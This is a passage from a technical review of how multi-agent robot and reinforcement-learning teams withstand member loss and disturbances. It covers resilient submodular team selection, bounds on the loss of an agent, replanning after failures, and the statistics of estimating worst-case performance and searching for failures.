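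Team Y is 1-robust for its eight targets, while team X would lose some of its ten if any member dropped out. But 1-robustness is a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't distinguish between team X losing one target and losing seven. *Robust Multiagent Collaboration Through Weighted Max-Min T-Joins* (2026) lists weaker standards from later work, including partial robustness and being cheap to repair after a loss. Demirović, Schwind and colleagues argue in *Recoverable Team Formation* (2018) that repairability suits some applications better than robustness.

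The definition also does not account for workload. Three warehouse robots that can each deliver shelves form a 2-robust team. If two are lost, the remaining robot can still do the task, but it has to make all the deliveries, and the return may fall by two thirds.

### Choosing a team against the worst removal

For returns that vary by degree, the most useful structure is diminishing returns, or submodularity. A return function is submodular if a member adds no more to a large group than to a smaller group within it:

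$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\;\ge\; f(A'\cup\{x\})-f(A') \quad\text{whenever } A\subseteq A' \text{ and } x\notin A'$$

The number of covered targets has this property. For example, a robot in team Y adds four targets if its double is absent and none if its double is present.

Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization*, use this property to choose a team from a larger pool $V$ of candidates. The aim is the team of a given size with the highest $W_k$. They call this resilience, though in the terms used here it is robustness. Their algorithm has two steps:

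1. Pick the $k$ candidates that are individually most valuable. These serve as bait for the adversary.
2. Fill the remaining places one at a time, always adding the candidate that contributes most, and ignore the bait while doing so.

How well this works depends on how much the candidates duplicate each other. The measure of duplication is the curvature

$$\kappa = 1-\min_{v\in V}\frac{f(V)-f(V\setminus\{v\})}{f(\{v\})}$$

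The fraction compares what a candidate adds to everyone else with what it achieves alone. If the pool consists only of team X's robots, nobody overlaps and $\kappa=0$. If it consists of team Y's robots, each one adds nothing to the other three and $\kappa=1$. For any monotone submodular return, meaning one that extra members never lower, the chosen team satisfies

$$\frac{W_k(\text{chosen team})}{W_k(\text{best possible team})}\;\ge\;\max\Big(1-\kappa,\;\frac{1}{k+1}\Big)\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\kappa}}{\kappa}$$

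The proof has two cases. If the adversary removes exactly the bait, the members from step 2 remain, and a standard result on choosing members one at a time gives the factor on the right. If the adversary spares some of the bait and removes other members instead, each spared bait member is worth at least as much on its own as the member lost in its place. It can therefore make up for the loss except where it overlaps with the other survivors, which is why the first factor shrinks as curvature grows.

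Suppose the pool contains all eight robots from teams X and Y, and the designer must pick four that can withstand one loss. The bait is the robot with seven targets. Step 2 adds one robot from each of team Y's pairs and then a robot with a single target. This team covers 16 targets, or nine after the worst loss, and no other choice of four does better.

With two losses, the algorithm chooses a suboptimal team. The bait is now the robot with seven targets and one of the robots with four. Step 2 doesn't take the bait into account, so it picks a robot from each pair, and one of these duplicates a bait robot. An adversary can then remove the robot with seven targets and the four-target robot that has no duplicate on the team, leaving two robots that cover the same four targets. A team whose robots cover 7, 4, 4 and 1 separate targets would still cover five after the worst two losses. The algorithm's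 team therefore achieves 80% of the best possible worst case, well above the guaranteed 21%.

Tzoumas and colleagues found a similar gap between the guarantee and actual performance. They had the algorithm choose seven elements from pools of 8 to 15, small enough to find the best choice by brute force, and allowed between one and six removals. The algorithm reached about 98% of the optimum on average. With the curvatures in these tests, which were above 0.9, the formula guarantees only about 9% for six removals. (The paper gives 14%, which leaves out the second factor.)

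The guarantee's main advance was to cover any number of losses. An earlier algorithm, in *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (2015), guarantees about 29% of the optimum for large teams, but only for up to $\sqrt{2N}$ losses, or 14 in a team of 100. The 29% guarantee is still better than the newer bound when duplication is high and several members may fail.

### From choosing members to planning their routes

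The same idea works for a fixed team whose routes have yet to be chosen. In *Resilient Active Information Acquisition with Teams of Robots* (2021), Schlotfeldt, Tzoumas and Pappas assign the bait robots the individually most informative routes and plan the others' routes as if the bait didn't exist. An attack blinds robots, possibly only for a while, and the team replans at intervals. The first factor of the guarantee carries over, but a practical route planner halves it. The guarantee covers only a single planning window in which the attack stays the same, not the whole mission.

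Finding the worst attack is NP-hard. According to Schlotfeldt and colleagues, brute force is already too slow for real-time use with five robots. They used a greedy algorithm to choose the attacks in their experiments, which included teams of ten with two or six robots under attack. Their planner beat one that ignored attacks, under both greedy and random attacks. A greedy attack may be milder than the worst one, so these "worst-case" results could be better than the true worst case.

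A team can also keep most of its coverage and still fail because the survivors lose contact. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example with eight robots in *Failure-Resilient Multi-Robot Coordination with k-Connectivity Constrained Submodular Maximization*. Under a plan that considered only coverage, 36 of the 56 ways to lose three robots split the radio network, while none did under their plan. They don't need to check every combination of losses because, by a classical result in graph theory, a network stays connected after any $k$ removals if every two robots have at least $k+1$ separate paths between them.

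With this protection, the team tracks almost as many targets when the robots are close together, but somewhat fewer when they are spread thinly. In the sparsest setting, the worst removal still split the network in 12.5% of planning rounds, compared with 24.7% for the plan based on coverage alone. The guarantee assumes that the team starts out well connected, which presumably wasn't always true in that setting.

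None of these guarantees helps much when members depend on each other. In the predator-prey game that Phan and colleagues used, a capture requires two predators. The first predator adds nothing without the second, so returns increase with team size before they diminish. Schlotfeldt and colleagues have a bound of $(1-c)^2$ for functions that are not submodular, where $c$ is one minus the smallest ratio between what a member adds to one group and what it adds to another. A predator that adds something only with a partner makes $c$ equal to 1, so the guarantee drops to zero.

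### Bounding the loss of one agent

Mahajan and colleagues bound the effect of losing an agent without assuming submodularity. They describe each agent $i$ by a list $c_i$ of $d$ capabilities, such as speed and accuracy, and a weight $a_i$ for its influence on the team. The weights add up to 1. Rewards and state changes are weighted averages of what the agents' capabilities would produce. If agent $n$ disappears and the other weights grow in proportion, the best achievable value changes from $V^*$ to $V^*_-$, with

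$$|V^*_- - V^*| \;\le\; a_n\cdot\frac{s_{\max}+\gamma\, d\, V_{\text{mid}}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\cdot\Big\lVert \sum_{i<n}\frac{a_i c_i}{1-a_n}-c_n\Big\rVert_\infty$$

Here $s_{\max}$ measures the size of the rewards, and $V_{\text{mid}}$ is half the value of the best starting state. The last factor is the largest difference in any one capability between the lost agent and the weighted average of the others. Losing an agent matters little if that agent has little influence or if the others resemble it on average.

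The constant in the middle is large. With a discount factor of 0.99, three capabilities and a best starting state with a value of 20, it is at least 3,000. If the lost agent has a quarter of the influence and differs from the average of the others by 0.1, the bound on the change in value is at least 75, far more than the team could lose.

The model also implies, oddly, that losing one of several identical agents doesn't reduce performance, because the last factor is then zero. Four identical warehouse robots would perform no better than three, because the model averages the agents' contributions instead of adding them. It therefore accounts for lost skills but not for having fewer agents to share the work. The bound also compares the best policy before the loss with the best policy after it. A team that keeps its old policy may do worse, and Mahajan and colleagues note that this case needs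 a separate bound.

### Replanning after random losses

Simulation makes it easier to study how a team reacts to a loss. In *United We Stand*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) simulated 20 underwater vehicles that collect data from 200 sensors scattered over a 4 km by 4 km square. Each vehicle can take nine actions and plans its own route by tree search, trying out many sequences of actions and concentrating on the promising ones. Vehicles fail without warning, and the data they have collected is lost.

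In the standard method, Dec-MCTS, each vehicle scores a route by its marginal contribution, the team's total with the vehicle minus the total without it. Diminishing returns make this score misleading after a failure. When a teammate fails, the marginal contribution of a survivor's current route stays the same or rises, because fewer vehicles cover the same sensors. The score therefore doesn't prompt the survivor to change its route, even though the team's total has dropped.

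Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate this with two agents that together collect 11 diamonds. Agent 1 contributes one diamond by going right. When agent 2 fails, agent 1 could collect more by going down, but it still goes right because that route's score hasn't changed.

The paper's own method, A-MCTS, scores every route by the team's total, so a failure lowers the score and the search looks for alternatives. This change alone makes the scores too noisy, because each vehicle is uncertain about the others' plans. The vehicles therefore exchange shortlists of ten routes and simulate a game in which each gradually shifts towards routes that would have scored better than the ones it chose. Each vehicle then plans assuming the others will follow the resulting joint plan.

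In experiments that varied the share of vehicles that failed, A-MCTS collected the most data at every failure level. Every vehicle was equally likely to fail, at a random time. In the main experiments, half the vehicles failed, and A-MCTS's lead grew to 20% in larger teams. Without failures, it collected about as much data as Dec-MCTS, so the adaptation didn't noticeably reduce the intact team's performance.

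All these results are means over random losses, with confidence intervals for the mean. The problem statement allows failures to follow any rule, but the experiments include no search for a harmful one. There are 184,756 ways to lose half of 20 vehicles, and the worst is probably much more damaging than a typical one, because an adversary would pick the vehicles that carry the most data.

In a separate experiment, the study did vary the timing of the loss, with a random half of the vehicles failing after two, four or six actions. The lead of A-MCTS over Dec-MCTS shrank from 15% to 10% as the failures came later, because the survivors had fewer actions left to revisit the sensors, and they would have none if the failure came after the last action.

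The remaining members also have to detect the loss. They treat a teammate as failed after a certain number of missed messages. Waiting for up to five missed messages did no visible harm, but waiting longer reduced the amount of data collected.

### Drones that learned with teams of different sizes

The November 2026 drone study by Lamenza and colleagues uses a trained policy instead of planning during the mission. Between one and eight drones have 500 seconds to collect data from up to 36 sensors. At each step, every active drone fails with probability $p$, but the last one always survives. The researchers trained three policies at different failure rates for 25 million steps each, and tested each policy for 2,000 episodes per setting.

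| Failure rate in training | Success without failures | Success at $p=0.0005$ | Success at $p=0.002$ | Mean time without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.66% | 31.2 s |
| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 99.09% | 98.92% | 36.2 s |
| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 99.60% | 32.9 s |

The table confirms that training with varied team sizes was enough and that adding failures brought no consistent benefit. The policy trained with few failures was the slowest, but each policy was trained only once, so this may be due to chance. About half of its five-second deficit comes from failed missions, each of which counts as 500 seconds.

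A training step with eight drones produces eight times as much experience as a step with one, so the researchers started more episodes with small teams. This raised the success rate of lone drones by 9.7 percentage points compared with choosing all team sizes equally often. The most severe loss leaves a lone drone, so this change may matter more for the worst case than adding failures to training.

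The failure rates in the table are lower than they look. If a step lasts one second, a drone with a failure rate of 0.002 has only a 6% chance of failing during a 31-second mission. The comparison with a policy trained only in teams of five was harsher because it raised $p$ as high as 1, where four of the five drones fail after the first step. The policy trained with varied team sizes still had a high success rate, which is good evidence that it can handle large, early losses. But success only requires finishing within 500 seconds, which is plenty of time for a lone drone, so the success rate doesn't show how much slower the mission becomes.

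This study also reports average performance over random losses, rather than the worst case over which drones fail and when. Data from a failed drone still counts, unlike in the underwater study, so a late loss should do less damage here. The worst time to lose a drone may be when it has almost reached a remote group of sensors and its teammates are far away.

Because the drones share one policy, a search for the worst case could start with a small set of tests. A team of eight can lose between one and seven drones, so trying each number at ten moments takes 70 tests. In each test, the evaluator could remove the drones closest to the most isolated sensors instead of choosing at random.

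## Estimating a worst case from a finite number of tests

Evaluators can only estimate a worst case, because they test a limited number of cases and run a limited number of episodes in each. Chance makes the lowest measured average too low, and untested harmful cases make it too high.

### The lowest of many noisy averages

Suppose a team is tested on a suite the size of the one that Phan and colleagues used for RADAR, with 40 cases and 50 episodes per case. Its true mean score is 0.70 in every case, and single episodes vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.042. Some of the 40 averages fall below 0.70 by chance, and the measured worst case is the lowest of them. If the averages are normally distributed, the lowest is on average 2.16 standard errors below the true mean. The measured worst case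 is therefore about 0.61, which is 0.09 too low.

Repeating the whole procedure doesn't help. Averaging the worst case over 20 training runs, as Phan and colleagues did, would give a more precise estimate of 0.61, not of 0.70. (Their own scores probably contain a smaller error, because their cases weren't equally hard.)

The general result comes from van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*. He states it for the highest of several averages, but it holds for the lowest with the signs reversed. If $g_c$ is the true mean in case $c$ and $\hat g_c$ the measured one, then

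$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_c \hat g_c\big]\;\le\;\min_c g_c$$

The lowest measured average is an unbiased estimate of worst-case performance only if it always comes from the truly worst case. The estimate is therefore nearly correct for a team with one obvious weakness but too low for a team that does equally well everywhere. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose team P's true score is 0.70 in all 40 cases, and team Q's is 0.65 in one case and 0.90 in the other 39. P has the better worst case, but its expected test result is 0.61, compared with 0.65 for Q.

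Using the highest of several scores has distorted published comparisons in the same way. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined two algorithms for Atari games, CURL and DER. CURL's published scores were higher than DER's, but they came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum over evaluations. When the researchers applied the same procedure to DER, it scored far higher than CURL.

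Evaluators usually correct for this by choosing the worst case with one set of episodes and scoring it with another. After the 2,000 episodes in the example, the evaluator runs the lowest-scoring case for 50 more, which adds 2.5% to the number of episodes. The expected score on the new episodes is 0.70, since bad luck in that case's first 50 episodes doesn't affect the next 50.

If the cases differ in difficulty, however, the fresh score is too high on average, because the evaluator sometimes picks a case that isn't the worst. Van Hasselt proves this as well, and shows that the new error can be larger than the one it replaces. Suppose there are two cases, with true means of 0.60 and 0.65, and 50 episodes for each. The plain minimum is 0.007 too low on average. If the evaluator chooses with half of the episodes and scores with the other half, the choice is wrong 28% of the time and the result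 is 0.014 too high on average. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) explains that swapping the two halves and averaging both results makes the estimate less noisy. The average error stays the same.

Every estimator makes such errors for some set of cases. But one score is too low on average and the other too high, so reporting both gives the reader a range that, on average, contains the suite's true minimum.

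### Failures that never come up

A fresh sample corrects the score of a case in the suite and does nothing about cases outside it. If a failure occurs in 1% of episodes, 100 random episodes miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 299 episodes. For a small failure rate $p$, the number is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

After $n$ episodes without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Guo and colleagues ran 32 battles per test, and their intact MAPPO team won all of them, but a team that loses one battle in 20 would also win 32 in a row about 19% of the time.

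For very rare failures the numbers become impractical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company has to show that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and by the formula this takes about 300 million miles without a crash. (The paper's appendix puts the chance of missing a failure in $2/p$ tests at over 50%, but its own formula gives 14%.)

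Adding test cases makes the suite less likely to omit the worst one. With a fixed budget, though, it also leaves fewer episodes for each case, which makes the minimum noisier. The table shows this for 2,000 episodes and equally hard cases.

| Cases | Episodes per case | Average error of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | −0.03 |
| 40 | 50 | −0.09 |
| 200 | 10 | −0.26 |

A sensible compromise is to screen many cases with a few episodes each, then rerun the few lowest-scoring cases for many more episodes and discard their first scores. The errors from noise and from missing cases won't reliably cancel out. An evaluator can estimate the size of the first, but the second depends on cases nobody has run.

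### Quantiles and CVaR

A less extreme measure than the minimum is less sensitive to a single unlucky result. Suppose a team's average returns in ten test cases, sorted from lowest to highest, are

$$0,\;4,\;11,\;13,\;15,\;16,\;17,\;18,\;20,\;22$$

The 30% quantile is the value that the lowest 30% of results do not exceed, which here is 11, the third-lowest return. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the mean of the results up to that quantile. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

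$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid X\le q_\alpha(X)\big]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the quantile for the share $\alpha$. At 30% it is the mean of 0, 4 and 11, which is 5. The next table shows how the measures react when the second-worst case gets worse, and when the evaluator adds ten easy cases.

| Measure | Original list | 4 becomes 0 | Ten cases with a return of 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|
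| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% quantile | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| 30% CVaR | 5 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| Mean | 13.6 | 13.2 | 16.8 |

The quantile doesn't depend on how bad the results below it are. It would be 11 whether the team scored 0 or 10 in both of its worst cases. CVaR does depend on those scores, which makes it the better summary of bad outcomes.

Both settle on a fixed value as the evaluator draws more cases at random, while the minimum can only keep falling. In exchange they give up the guarantee. A true minimum of 5 over all cases would mean that the team's average return is never below 5. A CVaR of 5 allows cases with a return of 0, as in this list. It also depends on how often each kind of case appears, so padding the suite with easy cases nearly doubles it and leaves the minimum where it was. (Whether CVaR is the right thing to aim for is a separate dispute.)

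The gain in stability disappears if the chosen share is too small for the sample. With 50 episodes, a 10% CVaR is the mean of the five worst results, and a 2% CVaR is the minimum. Gross and colleagues measured how unreliable extreme quantiles are by repeatedly estimating a threshold that only 1% of starting states should exceed, using 25 episodes each time. The share of states that actually exceeded the threshold averaged 4.4% and mostly ranged from 0.4% to 12.1%. With 250 episodes, the average was 1.3%.

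Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution instead, as the share of results above each possible score. Of the ten cases in the list, 80% score above 10 and 20% score above 18. Readers can take any quantile from the plot. For a single number, they prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. This is a good way to compare algorithms after a few training runs, but it leaves out the worst results, which are the ones that matter here. The interquartile mean of the ten cases is about 15, and would still be about 15 if the two worst returns were both 0 or both 10.

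### Variation across training runs

More test episodes give a better picture of one trained team. Training again with different random numbers can produce a team with different weaknesses, so a claim about a training method needs several runs. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_e$ the one between episodes, the mean score in a given case over $R$ runs with $n$ episodes each has a standard error of

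$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Rn}}$$

With $\sigma_r=0.1$, $\sigma_e=0.3$, five runs and 50 episodes per run, the standard error of the mean is 0.049. Running 100 times as many episodes per run would lower it only to 0.045, while 20 runs of 50 episodes would lower it to 0.024.

Chan and colleagues proposed separate measures for the two sources of variation. They compute the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and the CVaR of the final scores across training runs, then do the same across episodes of a finished policy. They trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks and ran every finished policy 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but their finished policies were relatively unreliable. These were single agents, but a method for training teams can also have the best typical performance and still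 produce policies with bad episodes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies these measures to network defence, reporting the interquartile range across runs and the CVaR across episodes.

Few studies of teams have enough runs to estimate a worst case reliably. With five runs, the CVaR of the worst fifth is the score of the worst run. Agarwal and colleagues report that three to ten runs are normal in deep reinforcement learning. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, drew random subsets of the runs, and found that estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs. Measuring the worst runs would presumably take more.

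Error bars on worst-case returns are easy to misread. As *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) points out, the standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while the confidence interval describes how uncertain their mean is. Suppose five training runs produce teams with worst-case returns of 12, 12, 12, 11 and 3. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.9. The usual 95% confidence interval, the mean plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, is 6.5 to 13.5, yet one team's worst case is 3, far outside it. An owner who trains and deploys a single team should care more about the standard deviation than the confidence interval.

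The interval is also too narrow, because the factor 1.96 assumes a large sample. For five runs the correct factor is 2.78, and even that assumes normally distributed scores, which these clearly aren't. In one example, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes several kinds of interval from ten runs of one algorithm. Four of them did not contain the mean estimated from 250 runs. An interval with weaker assumptions did, but such intervals are extremely wide.

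An owner who already has a finished team can test only that team and ignore training runs that were never deployed. But anyone who trains 20 teams and keeps the one with the best measured worst case should test it again, because the highest of 20 noisy scores is probably too high.

### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most episodes on situations that the agents handle easily. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition. A good agent fails too rarely to provide examples for this training. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, their simulated humanoid, which has to stay standing, fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained the network on earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent from the one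 with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

| | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes to find a failure, guided | Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random | Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two columns are medians over five agents. The median speed-up was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The advantage in computing time was smaller, at 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid, because the prediction network also needed training.

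The last two columns give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Because the search picks risky starts more often than they occur in normal operation, the evaluator has to weight each failure by how often its start occurs in normal operation, divided by how often the search picks it. Suppose warehouse shifts start with all orders in one narrow aisle 1% of the time, but the search picks such starts in half of the tests. The team fails in 40% of them and never fails otherwise, so the raw failure rate in the tests is 20%. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which gives a corrected rate of 0.4%. This matches the true rate, 40% of 1%.

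The weights are correct even if the network predicts badly, as long as every start from which the agent could fail has some chance of being selected. Bad predictions only make the estimate noisier, but in a limited test the estimate is then often too low, because the search rarely visits failures that the network does not predict. The approach depends on weak and strong versions of an agent failing in similar ways. A simpler search that reran the starts of past training failures found no failures for one of the humanoids, which had learned to handle those poses.

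### Disagreement between teammates

Uesato and colleagues tested single agents. In their search for bad starting positions in fully working teams, Gross and colleagues used a warning sign that only teams have. In Q-learning, each agent estimates the return it can still expect after each possible action. Agents that share their rewards should expect roughly the same total. If one expects 100 and another 20 from the same state, at least one of them is probably wrong, and they may be about to get in each other's way. The method, DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), adds up the differences over all pairs of agents:

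$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_{a}Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_{a}Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|$$

Here $Q_i(o_i,a)$ is agent $i$'s estimate for action $a$ given its observation $o_i$. The evaluator first measures $D$ in 25 starting states and sets a threshold at the 90th percentile. After that, the evaluator runs full episodes only from starting states above the threshold. Checking a starting state takes one pass through each agent's network, so rejecting it takes almost no computation.

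A failure here is a return in the lowest 5% of what the same team earns from random starts, so random testing always has a failure rate of about 5%, apart from the effect of tied scores. Failure rates can therefore be used to compare search methods across games, but not to compare teams, since even an excellent team "fails" in about 5% of random episodes.

The researchers added DisQ to random testing and to a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the starting positions that gave the lowest returns. They repeated each search 25 times, with a limit of 1,000 episodes per search. They used four games. In Speaker Listener, one agent has to direct another to a target. In Simple Spread, agents have to spread out over landmarks without colliding. The other two were the coin-collecting game and a game where a knight and a wizard hold off zombies. The table gives the percentage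 of executed episodes that were failures.

| Game and type of network | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread (3 agents), shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Simple Spread (3 agents), separate | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Coin collecting, shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
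| Coin collecting, separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight and wizard, shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Knight and wizard, separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

DisQ worked best in Speaker Listener. With separate networks, its genetic version found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The genetic algorithm without DisQ found more failures in total, 2,691, but it ran 25,000 episodes, so DisQ is mainly useful when each episode takes a lot of time or compute.

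The results are mixed across ten settings of Simple Spread, which combine two to six agents with both types of network. Adding DisQ to random testing raised the failure rate in nine settings, though sometimes only slightly. Adding it to the genetic algorithm raised the rate in just five. With three agents and a shared network, DisQ discarded most of the failures that the genetic algorithm would otherwise have found.

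In the knight and wizard game, no method found noticeably more failures than random testing. The agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in return, compared with 7% in two-agent Simple Spread, so searching over starting positions could help little. With a shared network, 85% of the failures in this game involved no large disagreement at any step.

The method also needs well-trained agents, because a half-trained agent's value estimates are poor whether or not its teammate agrees. In two-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, the failure rate under DisQ was 2.7% after 10 million training steps, lower than under random testing. After 100 million steps it was 7.7%, higher than under random testing. DisQ also doesn't work with algorithms such as MAPPO, whose agents have no separate value estimates to compare.

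The biased minimum also affects the genetic algorithm. It keeps the two starting positions with the lowest returns out of 200, but it runs only one episode from each, and the game randomizes everything else about the start. In the coin-collecting game, the positions explain only 3% to 4% of the variation in return. The algorithm therefore selects mostly for bad luck, and a second episode from the same positions would probably not have such a low return.

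### An upper bound without a failure rate

The worst case that a search finds, like the lowest score in a shared suite, is only an upper bound on the true minimum, even after fresh episodes have confirmed it. The true minimum can be much lower. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), cooperative teams that had trained against adversaries did well against those adversaries but failed against stronger ones trained specifically for the test. The researchers suspect that the training adversaries were too weak to come close to the worst case.

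It is therefore safer to train a custom adversary against each finished policy, as Li, Guo and colleagues did. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) does this for simulated robots and averages the results over five random seeds. Training several adversaries for each policy would give a tighter bound, because the evaluator could keep the most harmful one and score it again with fresh episodes.

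The failure rate among the episodes a search selects can differ from the team's overall failure rate. In Speaker Listener, 22.7% of the episodes that DisQ selected were failures, but the team failed in only 5% of random episodes. The weights that Uesato and colleagues used can't correct this, because DisQ never selects starts below its threshold. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 78% of the failures began from such starts. An evaluator who wants to estimate the failure rate as well as find a bad case must also run episodes from a random sample of the rejected starts.

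## Withstanding a failure and recovering from it

When a robot jams in an aisle, somebody may clear it 20 minutes later. A worst-case return measures what the other robots deliver in the meantime, but not how soon deliveries get back to normal afterwards. RADAR's worst-case scores, for example, leave out this recovery.

Li and colleagues define the two abilities separately. Let $u$ be a disturbance from a set $\mathcal{U}$. Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance lasts:

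$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_0\Big]\Big]$$

Resilience is the expected return once the disturbance has ended, starting from the state $s_u$ in which it left the team at time $t_u$:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_{t_u}=s_u\Big]\Big]$$

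Both formulas hold the policy $\pi$ fixed, so the agents have to recover without learning a new one. The second formula applies only to disturbances that end, which excludes the permanent loss of an agent.

Both formulas average over disturbances, so neither is a worst-case measure. A team that earns 90 under each of nine disturbances and 0 under a tenth has a robustness of 81. To measure the worst case, an evaluator would have to replace the outer average with a minimum over $u$.

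The resilience score also depends partly on robustness, because each team starts its recovery from the state it reached during the jam. A team that coped well with the jam may have few shelves out of place when the aisle clears. Starting every team from the same disturbed states would better separate resilience from robustness.

### One ability without the other

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two pairs of simulated quadrotors (small four-rotor drones). In one task, each drone has its own target, and the disturbance distorts both drones' observations in whatever direction misleads them most. The drones got close to their targets but kept drifting off. Once the distortion stopped, they flew to the targets without trouble, so the policy is resilient but not robust.

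In the other task, the drones share a target, and the disturbance adds more and larger obstacles. The drones still reached the target, with minor collisions. The researchers then restored the normal obstacles and restarted the drones from the disturbed states. One drone accelerated too hard and overshot, and both struggled to settle at the target. This policy is robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix prints the two cases under each other's headings.)

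The second failure happened mainly because the policy couldn't handle short flights, rather than because of damage. The disturbed states were closer to the target than the states where normal episodes start. The self-play agents in Overcooked had a similar problem when new partners led them into unfamiliar situations, and training from more varied starting states helped.

### A study with 82,620 tests

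Li and colleagues then measured both abilities on a large scale, in four simulated environments modelled on real robots, road traffic and power grids.

| Environment | What the agents control | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands | Two robot hands that push, stack, throw and catch objects | 6 |
| Quadrotors | Drones that fly in formation, sometimes among obstacles | 6 |
| Traffic | Traffic lights, or cars that follow a leading car | 3 |
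| Voltage | Solar inverters that keep a power grid within its voltage limits | 3 |

Of the 13 disturbances, six distort observations, six distort actions, and one changes the environment, for example the weight of objects. The distortions of observations and actions come in three kinds: random noise, the most harmful change at each single step, and the changes chosen by a trained adversary. Each kind affects either all agents slightly, with a strength of 0.1, or one agent more strongly, with a strength of 0.2. (For an adversary that controls one agent's actions, the appendix instead describes a complete takeover.)

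Eight of the 13 disturbances are therefore optimised to do harm, even though the formulas average over them. The score for the environmental disturbance is the worst result from 50 episodes with randomly drawn conditions, so noise biases it downward. The disturbance closest to a faulty team member distorts one agent's actions. No disturbance removes an agent or replaces it with another competent one.

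The researchers trained teams without disturbances, using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. They varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Changing one at a time gave 34 configurations. Training each configuration on 18 tasks with five random seeds produced 3,060 teams. Each team took 27 tests, for a total of 82,620: one without a disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience.

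### When a high normal return predicts robustness

Under mild disturbances, teams with a high normal return also tended to be robust and resilient. This link weakened as disturbances reduced return more. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, which measure how regularly the link weakens as the damage grows, not how strong it is. The link itself was strong for the environmental disturbance, with correlations above 0.88 for robustness and above 0.95 for resilience.

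Teams' scores with and without a mild disturbance are bound to be somewhat related, because a disturbance that hardly changes the return leaves the ranking almost unchanged, and a badly trained team scores low either way. The finding that the ranking becomes unreliable under severe disturbances is more useful, because those determine the worst case.

Distorted actions were an exception to the regular pattern. For robustness, the correlation between damage and the weakening of the link was only 0.37, which could be chance. This was mostly because MADDPG coped unusually well when a single agent misbehaved. Without MADDPG, the correlation rose to 0.69, although excluding an algorithm after seeing that it doesn't fit weakens this evidence. MADDPG adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so its agents get used to teammates whose actions are slightly off. MAPPO and HAPPO did better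 with distorted observations.

Robustness to one disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to others. Teams that withstood distorted actions didn't necessarily withstand distorted observations or a changed environment. Teams that withstood a slight distortion of all agents could fail under a stronger distortion of one agent. Li and colleagues attribute M3DDPG's weakness to this, since the method prepares each agent for small changes in everyone else's actions. This weakness may have contributed to M3DDPG's last place in the RADAR experiments.

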